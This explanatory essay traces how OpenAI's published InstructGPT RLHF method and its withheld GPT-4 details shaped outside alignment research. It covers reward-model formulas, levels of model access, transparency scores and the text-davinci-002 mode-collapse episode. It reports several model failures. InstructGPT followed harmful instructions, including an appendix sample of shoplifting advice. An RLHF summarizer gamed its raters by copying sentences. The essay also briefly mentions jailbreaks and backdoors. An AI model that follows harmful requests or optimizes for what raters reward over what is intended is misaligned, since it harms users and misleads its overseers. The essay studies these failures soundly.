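# The published InstructGPT method and the withheld GPT-4 details as precedents for outside alignment research

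## What outside researchers need to know about a model

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of it happens inside the companies that build the largest systems. The rest happens at universities, at non-profits and occasionally on personal blogs, and these researchers depend on what the companies choose to release. In 2022 OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, published the method it had used to train a model called InstructGPT on human preferences. In March 2023 it published a report on a stronger model, GPT-4, but withheld the design, the data, the computing power and the training method. How much those two decisions mattered to outside alignment research (work by people the model's developer does not employ) depends on what outsiders need to know about a model.

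### Making a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts these weights a little at a time, whenever the model gets something wrong. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most to the next step. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, inspect it and train it further.

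Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 60 percent of the training examples came from Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web that OpenAI had filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from a more selective set of web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it thought were better, so the model went through Wikipedia more than three times but saw less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

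Compute is the amount of arithmetic all this takes, and for a network like GPT-3 it follows from the other figures. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations per weight per token:

6 × 174.6 billion weights × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations

Anyone who knows two of three quantities (model size, amount of training data, and training compute) can work out the third, at least for a network that uses all its weights on every token. A developer that wants to hide the size of such a model must also withhold either the amount of data or the compute.

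Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, since both patterns occur in text on the internet. OpenAI, which used to sell access to the base model *davinci-002*, warns customers on the model's documentation page that such models "are not trained with instruction following".

The second stage, fine-tuning, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on a much smaller, more specific set of examples, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands according to Brown and colleagues. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Developers can also have people compare answers, then train the model towards the kind they prefer. This preference training is usually done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of the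 InstructGPT paper.

### Five things a developer can release

A recipe is a description of a training method detailed enough for others to attempt it. It lets outsiders investigate whether a fault belongs to the method or only to one company's product. Suppose a model that learned from human preferences flatters its users. If other teams follow the same steps with their own models and raters and also get flatterers, they have reason to suspect the method, and they can change one step at a time to find out which is responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so a university can do little with a recipe for pretraining one. It can do more with a recipe for fine-tuning, provided somebody has already supplied a base model.

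The code a developer ran lets an outsider check whether the training matched the description. Brown and colleagues meant to remove from GPT-3's training text anything that overlapped with the tests they would later give it. They planned to find any run of 13 words in common and cut it out, along with 200 characters on either side. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and retraining would have cost too much. Several tests lay almost entirely within the training text, so the team dropped them from the paper. The team found and disclosed the bug itself, but a reader with only the written rule could not have known about it. In alignment research, the same concern applies to the code that computes a model's reward, since a model may misbehave because the idea behind the reward was bad or because someone coded it incorrectly.

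With access to the training data, an outsider can check whether a model passed a safety test because it behaves well or because the test was in that data. GPT-3's developers ran a similar check on a reading test called DROP. They found that 94 percent of the examples overlapped with the training text, but when they read the matches, they saw that only the passages had appeared there, not the questions or answers. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) argues that outsiders may not need the training text itself if they can learn its sources, its make-up and how the developer cleaned it. That seems right for broad questions about where a model's behavior comes from, but those details would not have shown which parts of the DROP examples were in the training text.

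A researcher who has a model's weights can record its activations (the values that pass between layers while the model works), change them and see what happens to the output. Weights are therefore best suited to testing whether a model holds something that its answers do not show. For example, retraining the model on a few examples of compliance is one way to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to decline. This freedom to inspect and change the model is also the main argument against releasing weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall weights after release, that users can strip out the safeguards more easily, and that misuse happens where no one is monitoring.

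API access means sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back, without seeing the weights. If the developer serves the base model alongside the finished one, an outsider can give both the same prompts and compare their responses. This is enough to investigate whether a behaviour comes from pretraining or from preference training, a question that often comes up in alignment. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* also makes the point that studying a base model does not require its weights.

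Outside researchers who reach a model through an API can repeat an experiment on it only while the developer keeps it running. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024 and replaced them with two new base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page then listed 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both, and 23 October 2026 for GPT-4.

API access also comes in different levels. AI auditors call access limited to questions and answers "black-box". "Grey-box" access adds some internal values, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or the ability to fine-tune the model on one's own data without having a copy of it. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a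 model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), while fine-tuning helps bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting misses. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new users in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-box, grey-box and "white-box" access as cumulative, with white-box access including the weights. It puts training data, source code and training details in a separate category, "outside-the-box". This is better than a single ranking with the weights at the top, because the weights don't include a record of how they were produced.

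A researcher can download a model and still know very little about how its makers produced it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on what they disclose. Among those whose main models have open weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have far more influence, averaged 30, below the mean of about 41 for all 13. Training data and compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about, and none of the 13 adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

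The mean had been 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall may be because the index changed its criteria and added new companies, including xAI, which tied for last. But Wan and colleagues also found that most of the companies rated in both years scored lower the second time. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points. Among the six developers included in all three editions of the index, OpenAI ranked second in 2023 and fifth in 2025.

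### OpenAI's publishing before 2022

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research at the time but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In the less often quoted half of the same sentence, it expected sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" to become more important. The Charter gives no rule for work that falls under both expectations, such as a method for making a model follow instructions, which is safety research but also makes for a better product.

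OpenAI first acted on the warning on 14 February 2019, with GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion weights that wrote unusually coherent text. It announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and said it would not release the weights, training code or dataset because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model instead. It quoted the Charter as its reason, called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It accepted that some other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to keep their number down at first and give the field time to discuss it.

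In May OpenAI named the approach "staged release" and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models. It made a version with 345 million parameters public and shared the two larger ones with selected partners. It also released about 250,000 samples from each model for researchers studying how to detect machine-written text. The full weights followed in November. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) explained that it had seen no significant misuse in the meantime. For outsiders, then, the main effect of the GPT-2 decision was a nine-month delay.

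GPT-3 came the next year, and the paper by Brown and colleagues describes in detail how it was trained. The paper covers eight models, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, and gives the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for each. It also gives the data mixture, the total compute, the settings of the training algorithm and the formula used to decide which web pages to keep. OpenAI didn't release the weights, but the paper had enough detail for others to attempt the same thing, as Meta did with OPT-175B in 2022.

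OpenAI gave customers access to GPT-3 through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the model openly: selling access would pay for its research, hardly anyone but large companies could afford to run models of that size, and it could cut off people who misused an API. Only the last reason resembles the argument over GPT-2. Academics could apply for access, and tens of thousands of people did. The company started with "a very limited number of researchers" and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. An alignment researcher in 2020 could therefore read in detail how OpenAI had built GPT-3 but quite possibly could not send it a prompt.

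In the 2024 comment, OpenAI acknowledged that one benefit of open weights is academic research on the internals of models. It defended the API by citing a case in which it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines.

### What counts as a precedent

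A precedent here is a choice that other developers copy or that its maker later repeats. The GPT-2 release was a weaker precedent than OpenAI hoped. In August 2019 OpenAI predicted that staged release, combined with sharing models among partners, would be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days. By then OpenAI had already offered GPT-3 to the public through an API, and it did not later release the weights. The API was the company's first commercial product, and OpenAI launched it without any prediction about the future of publishing, but this arrangement lasted. By 2024 OpenAI was describing APIs and products like ChatGPT as its approach to releasing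 its flagship models.

However, if two companies withhold similar information, that is weak evidence that one followed the other, because both may have the same commercial reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. The evidence is stronger when a developer repeats an earlier reason or refers to the earlier decision, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it quoted its own Charter to explain why it was holding back GPT-2.

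## The InstructGPT paper of 2022

GPT-3 could do many different tasks, but customers had to word their prompts carefully. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of a plain request that failed. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments in French. (The team chose the prompt to illustrate the problem, but did not pick among the outputs.) They attributed such failures to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following instructions "helpfully and safely". To fix this, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on human preferences, and the resulting model, InstructGPT, wrote the frog story. OpenAI also gave the name InstructGPT to some models on sale that it had trained differently.

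### Demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning

The training had three steps, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 on these answers for 16 passes. After one pass, the model was already getting worse at predicting contractors' answers it had not seen, which is usually a sign to stop. OpenAI continued because people preferred the model's own answers after more passes.

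Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, a score. Its training minimises this quantity:

loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K, 2)) × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred (the winner) and y_l is the one the contractor rejected (the loser). The reward model, with weights θ, gives an answer y the score r_θ(x, y). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts a difference in scores into a probability. K is the number of answers the contractor ranked, and C(K, 2) = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among them. E is the average over the dataset of comparisons.

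Suppose a contractor ranks four answers, which makes C(4, 2) = 6 pairs. In one pair, the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, a difference of 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the model assigned a probability of about 69 percent to the contractor's choice. The loss for the pair is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the scores had been reversed, the loss would have been about 1.17. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss, which pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected ones down.

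The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. OpenAI therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. Nine answers to a prompt make 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. OpenAI solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which also saved compute because the network processed each answer only once.

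In the last step, the fine-tuned model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. PPO limits how far the model can move in one update. This step needs prompts but no further human labels. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and 256,000 answers, so each prompt came round about eight times. The training maximises:

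objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain[ log π_RL(x) ]

Researchers call the model in training the policy, hence the letter π, and φ stands for its weights. π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model gives the same answer. The first E is an average over prompts and the policy's answers to them. The second is an average over passages from GPT-3's pretraining text, so in that term x is a passage and not a prompt. β and γ are fixed numbers that set how much the two extra terms count.

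The β term penalizes the policy for drifting away from the supervised model. The reward model was trained only on answers that people compared, mostly answers by the supervised models, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. A policy trained only to maximize the score could produce answers that the reward model overrates and people dislike. The log ratio, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so researchers call the term a KL penalty.

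OpenAI set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty small. If training has made each token in a 50-token answer 1.2 times as likely as before, the whole answer is now about 9,100 times as likely. The natural logarithm of that is 9.1, and multiplying it by 0.02 gives a penalty of 0.18, which lowers a score of 1.2 to 1.02. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values and had people rate the results. Models trained with no penalty, or with one a hundred times stronger, did poorly, and the best values of β were around 0.01 to 0.02.

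The γ term counters a side effect of reinforcement learning, which made the model worse at some standard tests. The paper calls this loss an "alignment tax". For the largest model, given a few worked examples in each prompt, the score on French-to-English translation dropped from 39.9 to 26.6, and the score on a reading test called SQuADv2 from 69.8 to 52.0. OpenAI then mixed ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining text into every update, with γ at 27.8. Translation recovered to 36.8 and SQuADv2 to 69.9, but training took twice as long. A stronger KL penalty would have been simpler, but on the smallest model even a hundredfold increase did not restore the lost scores. Ouyang and colleagues care about the tax because developers may prefer to leave a model unaligned if aligning it makes it much worse at other tasks.

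The main text of the InstructGPT paper is misleading about which models OpenAI started from in two stages of training. It describes PPO as starting from "the SFT model", which suggests the one trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes. According to the appendix, OpenAI started PPO from another model, trained for only two passes with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in, and also used this model for π_SFT in the penalty. The main text also describes the reward model as starting from the SFT model, but the final one started from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had first trained on nine public datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". In OpenAI's own tests, neither choice mattered much.

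### Contractors and prompts

OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It screened them on how closely they agreed with its researchers about which text was sensitive and how to rank answers, and on how well they replied to delicate prompts. Of the 19 who filled in a voluntary survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and about three quarters were under 35.

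| Step | Training prompts | Written by contractors | From customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A good answer to each |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where a notice told users that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Contractors had to write most of the early prompts because people knew GPT-3 would not follow plain instructions well and rarely sent it any. Almost half of the customers' prompts asked the model to write something, and about 96 percent of the whole dataset was in English. The rankings give far more comparisons than there are prompts. The total is between 199,000 (if contractors ranked four answers to every prompt) and 1.2 million (if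 they ranked nine), minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped.

All the InstructGPT models, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights, learned from the same reward model of 6 billion weights. A reward model of 175 billion weights might have predicted preferences better, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute.

Contractors agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. Researchers agreed with each other about as often in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, so the contractors were probably not careless. Still, a different contractor might have chosen differently in roughly one comparison in four, and OpenAI had most comparisons labelled only once to save money. The reward model correctly predicted the choices of the contractors whose labels it was trained on 72.4 percent of the time, which is close to the rate at which contractors agreed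 with each other.

OpenAI told the contractors producing InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". One result of putting helpfulness first in training is a sample in the appendix in which InstructGPT gives advice on shoplifting, including how to switch bar codes and befriend an employee.

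Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned their models to the preferences of a particular group, not to "human values" in general. The group includes the contractors, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and customers. For most of the project, those customers had come off a waiting list that OpenAI had started with its own employees.

### What the models did better, and what they did not

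Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85 percent of the time, plus or minus 3 points. GPT-3 does better when its prompt opens with a few examples of the task, and they preferred InstructGPT to that version 71 percent of the time. The result that attracted the most attention was that they also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

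These tests favored InstructGPT in two ways. The prompts came from people who were using an early InstructGPT, so they suited it, and many of the judges had helped to train it. When OpenAI repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, the results were not much different. It also hired new contractors who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original team did. That rules out the possibility that the models had learned only the tastes of 40 people, though the new contractors came through the same two companies and so were probably quite similar.

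The tests also show how much OpenAI gained from its private prompts. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. People preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 percent of the time and to the T0 version 79 percent. The paper suggests that academic tasks favor work a computer can grade, such as classification and short answers. Such work made up about 18 percent of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 percent. An outsider in 2022 could download FLAN and T0, but not a large set of prompts from people using a language model for their own purposes.

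When a task called for using only information in the prompt, as in a summary, InstructGPT invented facts in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The evidence that it was more truthful is weaker on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The preprint reports truthful and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3". The NeurIPS version says only "more often", after two of the test's creators, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, pointed out to Ouyang and colleagues that the test's automatic scoring exaggerated the gains. The smallest InstructGPT, which people preferred to a GPT-3 one hundred times larger, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of its own size.

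When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent less toxic output than GPT-3. Without such a request, the two models were about equally toxic, and when a prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic. It had learned to follow instructions, including harmful ones, which the paper describes as perhaps the model's greatest limitation.

InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias. OpenAI gave the models pairs of sentences that differed only in, for example, whether a mechanic was "he" or "she", and measured how strongly each model favoured one. InstructGPT's preferences were about as strong as GPT-3's, and stronger when the prompt asked it to be respectful. OpenAI reported that the models seemed to become more certain of their choices, whether or not the choice matched a stereotype.

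InstructGPT made some odd mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also answered a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed by saying that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, the contractors had rewarded answers that hedged, and the reward model had learned this preference. They did not test this, which would have required collecting new comparisons under different instructions and training again.

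The alignment training took far less compute than pretraining GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), and the reinforcement learning took 60. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the reinforcement learning needed less than 2 percent as much. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, at least for their customers' tasks, money spent on aligning existing models did more good than money spent on training larger ones.

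### Earlier papers with the same core method

In its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI called RLHF "an existing technique". Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues had set out the approach in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. People compared short segments of an agent's behaviour, a network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on those predictions. The paper estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of human labour, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

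The reward formula in InstructGPT comes almost directly from this work. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, restates the 2017 version, in which the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 0 is

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₀) + e^(R₁))

where R₁ and R₀ are the predicted rewards added up over all the steps of each segment. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into the odds of winning a comparison. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(R₁) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₀))), which is σ(R₁ − R₀). A language model's answer gets one score for the whole text, so there is nothing to add up: R becomes r_θ(x, y), and minus the logarithm of P is the InstructGPT loss for one pair.

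In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text, using a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights. They asked people to pick the best of four outputs because people in early trials had struggled to give consistent numerical ratings. For simple changes of style, such as making a story sound more cheerful, 5,000 comparisons were enough. They also used the same KL penalty that InstructGPT later adopted, except that theirs measured drift from the language model before any training on human choices.

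Ziegler and colleagues worked out the best possible policy under this penalised objective. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Academics later used this result to develop direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate reward model. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, and leaving aside the pretraining term, two answers that began equally likely and scored 1.2 and 0.4 would end up with odds of e^40 to 1. A penalty this light would hardly restrain a model that trained for long enough. Ziegler and colleagues found a clear gap between their trained models and this optimum even after two million answers, so the limited length of training probably restrains the model too.

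In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment with summaries, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied. It copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. The contractors preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The method worked as designed, but the model learned what the contractors rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted. Readers in 2019 could have learned from this that the quality of RLHF depends heavily on the instructions and supervision given to the people who compare outputs.

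Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues addressed that problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the contractors carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time. The models were built like GPT-3, with up to 6.7 billion weights, and people preferred their summaries to the human-written originals. They chose the 1.3-billion-weight model's summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times the size with only supervised training. This result came two years before InstructGPT's best-known one and showed the same pattern on one narrow task.

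InstructGPT uses the same loss and penalised reward as that paper, but adds the averaging over K answers and the γ term. OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, lists four steps: train an initial model, collect comparisons, train a reward model, and fine-tune against it. InstructGPT describes the same process in three steps, combining the collection of comparisons with the training of the reward model.

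Ouyang and colleagues describe their work as "a direct application of RLHF" to a wide range of language tasks. They added grouped rankings and mixed in pretraining text. They also scaled the method from 6.7 billion weights to 175 billion and extended it from summaries to whatever customers typed. Their main contribution was evidence that this was worth doing, namely the preference results, the small alignment tax and the low cost. The basic recipe had been public since 2019, but the 2022 paper gave outside researchers a reason to use it on general-purpose models, along with settings that OpenAI had found to work at that scale.

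### What OpenAI released and what it kept

OpenAI released less working material for InstructGPT than for either of the earlier language projects. It had already withheld the training code in 2020, but it did release its comparison dataset and a larger model than in 2019.

| | Style and summaries, 2019 | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method and formulas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
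| Training code | Yes, for small models | No, only code to run the models | No |
| Trained weights | 124 million | 1.3 billion | None |
| Human comparisons | Some | 64,832 | None |

OpenAI's 2019 repository *lm-human-preferences* has commands for training a reward model and then fine-tuning a language model against it, though OpenAI had tested them only on the smallest GPT-2. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) provides people's comparisons of summaries, along with code to run the supervised model, the reward model and the final policy. Each comparison includes the post, both summaries, the contractor's choice and often a note on how the contractor interpreted a summary. A researcher could use these comparisons to study how people choose, or train a different reward model on the same choices and see what changed.

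The repository for OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022) contains a model card (a short description of the models), samples of their output on public tests, and links to two sets of labelling instructions, one for the final evaluations and one for judging toxicity. Outsiders could therefore read in full how OpenAI had graded the models, but not the instructions behind the training data, which told contractors to put helpfulness first. An alignment researcher would most want the training instructions, since the paper attributes the models' hedging to what the contractors had to reward.

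The paper's appendices give the learning rates and batch sizes for supervised fine-tuning and the reward model, the values of β and γ and how the team chose them, the number of answers in PPO training, and the results of trying alternatives. They do not state the PPO learning rates of the models the team kept. Ouyang and colleagues list the range they searched, report that without the pretraining mix every run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ failed, and explain that they kept the models people rated highest.

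NeurIPS requires authors to fill in a checklist, which records what the InstructGPT team thought it was disclosing. Ouyang and colleagues said they had specified all the training details but had not included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results. They also said they had not included the full text of the instructions to contractors, which they described as very long, or what the contractors earned.

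The paper gives no specific reason for withholding the weights. It repeats in general terms OpenAI's 2020 argument that an API lets the provider cut off abusers, but concedes that this can lead to "reduced transparency and increased centralization of power".

Privacy is a plausible reason for withholding the customers' prompts. Users had been notified that OpenAI might train on their text, but that did not give it permission to publish the text. Privacy explains the other omissions less well. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, and all of the answers, so OpenAI could have released most of that dataset without exposing what any customer had typed. Privacy does not apply to the training code either. Commercial interest would explain withholding both the contractors' data and the code, since OpenAI was selling models of this kind by 2022 but not in 2019.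 The paper does not mention commercial interest as a reason.

Outsiders soon found gaps in the written description. In October 2022 CarperAI, an open-source research group, created a repository, *BigModelName* (2022), to collect unanswered questions about RLHF and InstructGPT. One was why OpenAI had chosen a coefficient of 27.8 for the pretraining mix. The paper's appendix gives a partial answer. On the smallest model, any value of 20 or more recovered the lost test scores, and 27.8 seemed to work at every model size. The appendix does not explain why OpenAI chose 27.8 rather than, say, 25.

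OpenAI's 2020 summarization project gives a better idea of how much a written method leaves out, because outsiders also had its data and a finished model for comparison. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) was the first open reproduction of the project's finding that the gains from RLHF grow with model size, and it appeared more than three years after the original. It lists over 20 implementation details that matter for reproducing the method. Its models, with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights, outperformed the 1.3-billion model that OpenAI had released. A lack of suitable open base models or of interest, rather than the difficulty of the method, may explain some of the delay. But anyone who wanted to reproduce InstructGPT would need to gather their own prompts and pay their own contractors, and they had no released InstructGPT weights to check their results against.

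## The text-davinci-002 confusion: a published method and a different product

OpenAI did not release the weights of the models in the InstructGPT paper, but it sold access to other models under the same name. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on OpenAI's API and named RLHF as the company's "core technique". A footnote added that the models on sale were "updated versions" trained on the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different" method, which OpenAI promised to describe in a later publication. In March it released text-davinci-002, and many researchers assumed that OpenAI had trained it with the method in the InstructGPT paper.

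Outsiders relied heavily on text-davinci-002. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford benchmark, compared 30 language models and ranked it first for accuracy, robustness and fairness. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 62.0 percent, and the next best model scored 36.2. It was also by far the most accurate model on BBQ, a test of social bias, but when a question gave too little information to settle the answer, its answers were biased in the same direction as society. The paper credited the model's general success to "instruction-tuning", a broad term that applies whether or not OpenAI had used reinforcement learning.

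### Mode collapse

Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, was more specific in a post published on the forum LessWrong in the second week of November 2022. Its original title, "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", was later shortened to *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse here means a drastic bias towards particular answers or patterns where many others would be reasonable. Janus borrowed the term from research on image generators, some of which produce only a few kinds of picture.

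Each time Janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, the model produced nearly the same reply, that there was no one answer. It often gave its next token a probability above 99 percent. Janus then raised the temperature, a setting that evens out the odds between likely and unlikely tokens. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the output soon turned to nonsense, but until then it stayed close to the usual reply. When Janus rewrote parts of the reply and let the model continue from there, it often produced almost the same ending.

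In the clearest experiment, Janus gave the models a request for a random integer between 0 and 100, followed by the start of a reply, and measured the probability of each number as the next token. The older base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than any other number. When the request was worded differently, its most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10 and 70 percent.

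People are bad at picking random numbers too, so the model might have been imitating a person. Janus tried prompts in which someone merely reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. But when the prompt looked like a Python session, its choices were fairly even, and more even than davinci's.

Janus had reason to suspect reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for settling on whatever scores well, whereas pretraining penalises it for being more certain than the data justify. Contractors had no obvious reason to reward the number 97, but Janus could point to other models that had collapsed under RLHF. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, a model deliberately trained too hard against its reward model wrote every summary to one template, which included typos. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, told Janus about another model, trained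 to produce positive text, that steered every story towards a wedding party.

### The correction and the model index

On 19 November Janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after "multiple credible sources" said OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus had discussed the model's oddities "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. The original post even thanks people at OpenAI for useful discussions. Janus apologised for helping to spread the mistake, took RLHF out of the title and told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post attributed the model's behaviour to RLHF.

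The only official account Janus could find was the January footnote, which OpenAI had written before text-davinci-002 went on sale. OpenAI later gave more detail in its "Model index for researchers", a web page it has since taken down. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces two of its entries. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It called this method FeedME. For text-davinci-003, it used PPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

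In FeedME, people rate answers that models have written, and OpenAI trains the new model to imitate only those with full marks. It discards the rest, so an answer rated six has no more effect on the training than one rated two. FeedME has no reward model and no training term that keeps the new model close to the old one.

The starting model was different as well. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a newer model than the GPT-3 of the paper.

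| Model | Starting point | Training on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, as in the paper | GPT-3 | Demonstrations, then PPO with a reward model |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model |

The index most likely appeared between 28 and 30 November 2022. On 19 November, Janus knew of nothing from OpenAI beyond the footnote. A commenter under the correction later wrote that OpenAI had "just released" the descriptions, including the one for text-davinci-003, which went on sale on 28 November. Scale AI referred readers to the index in its post about the new model, *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) quoted that post on 30 November.

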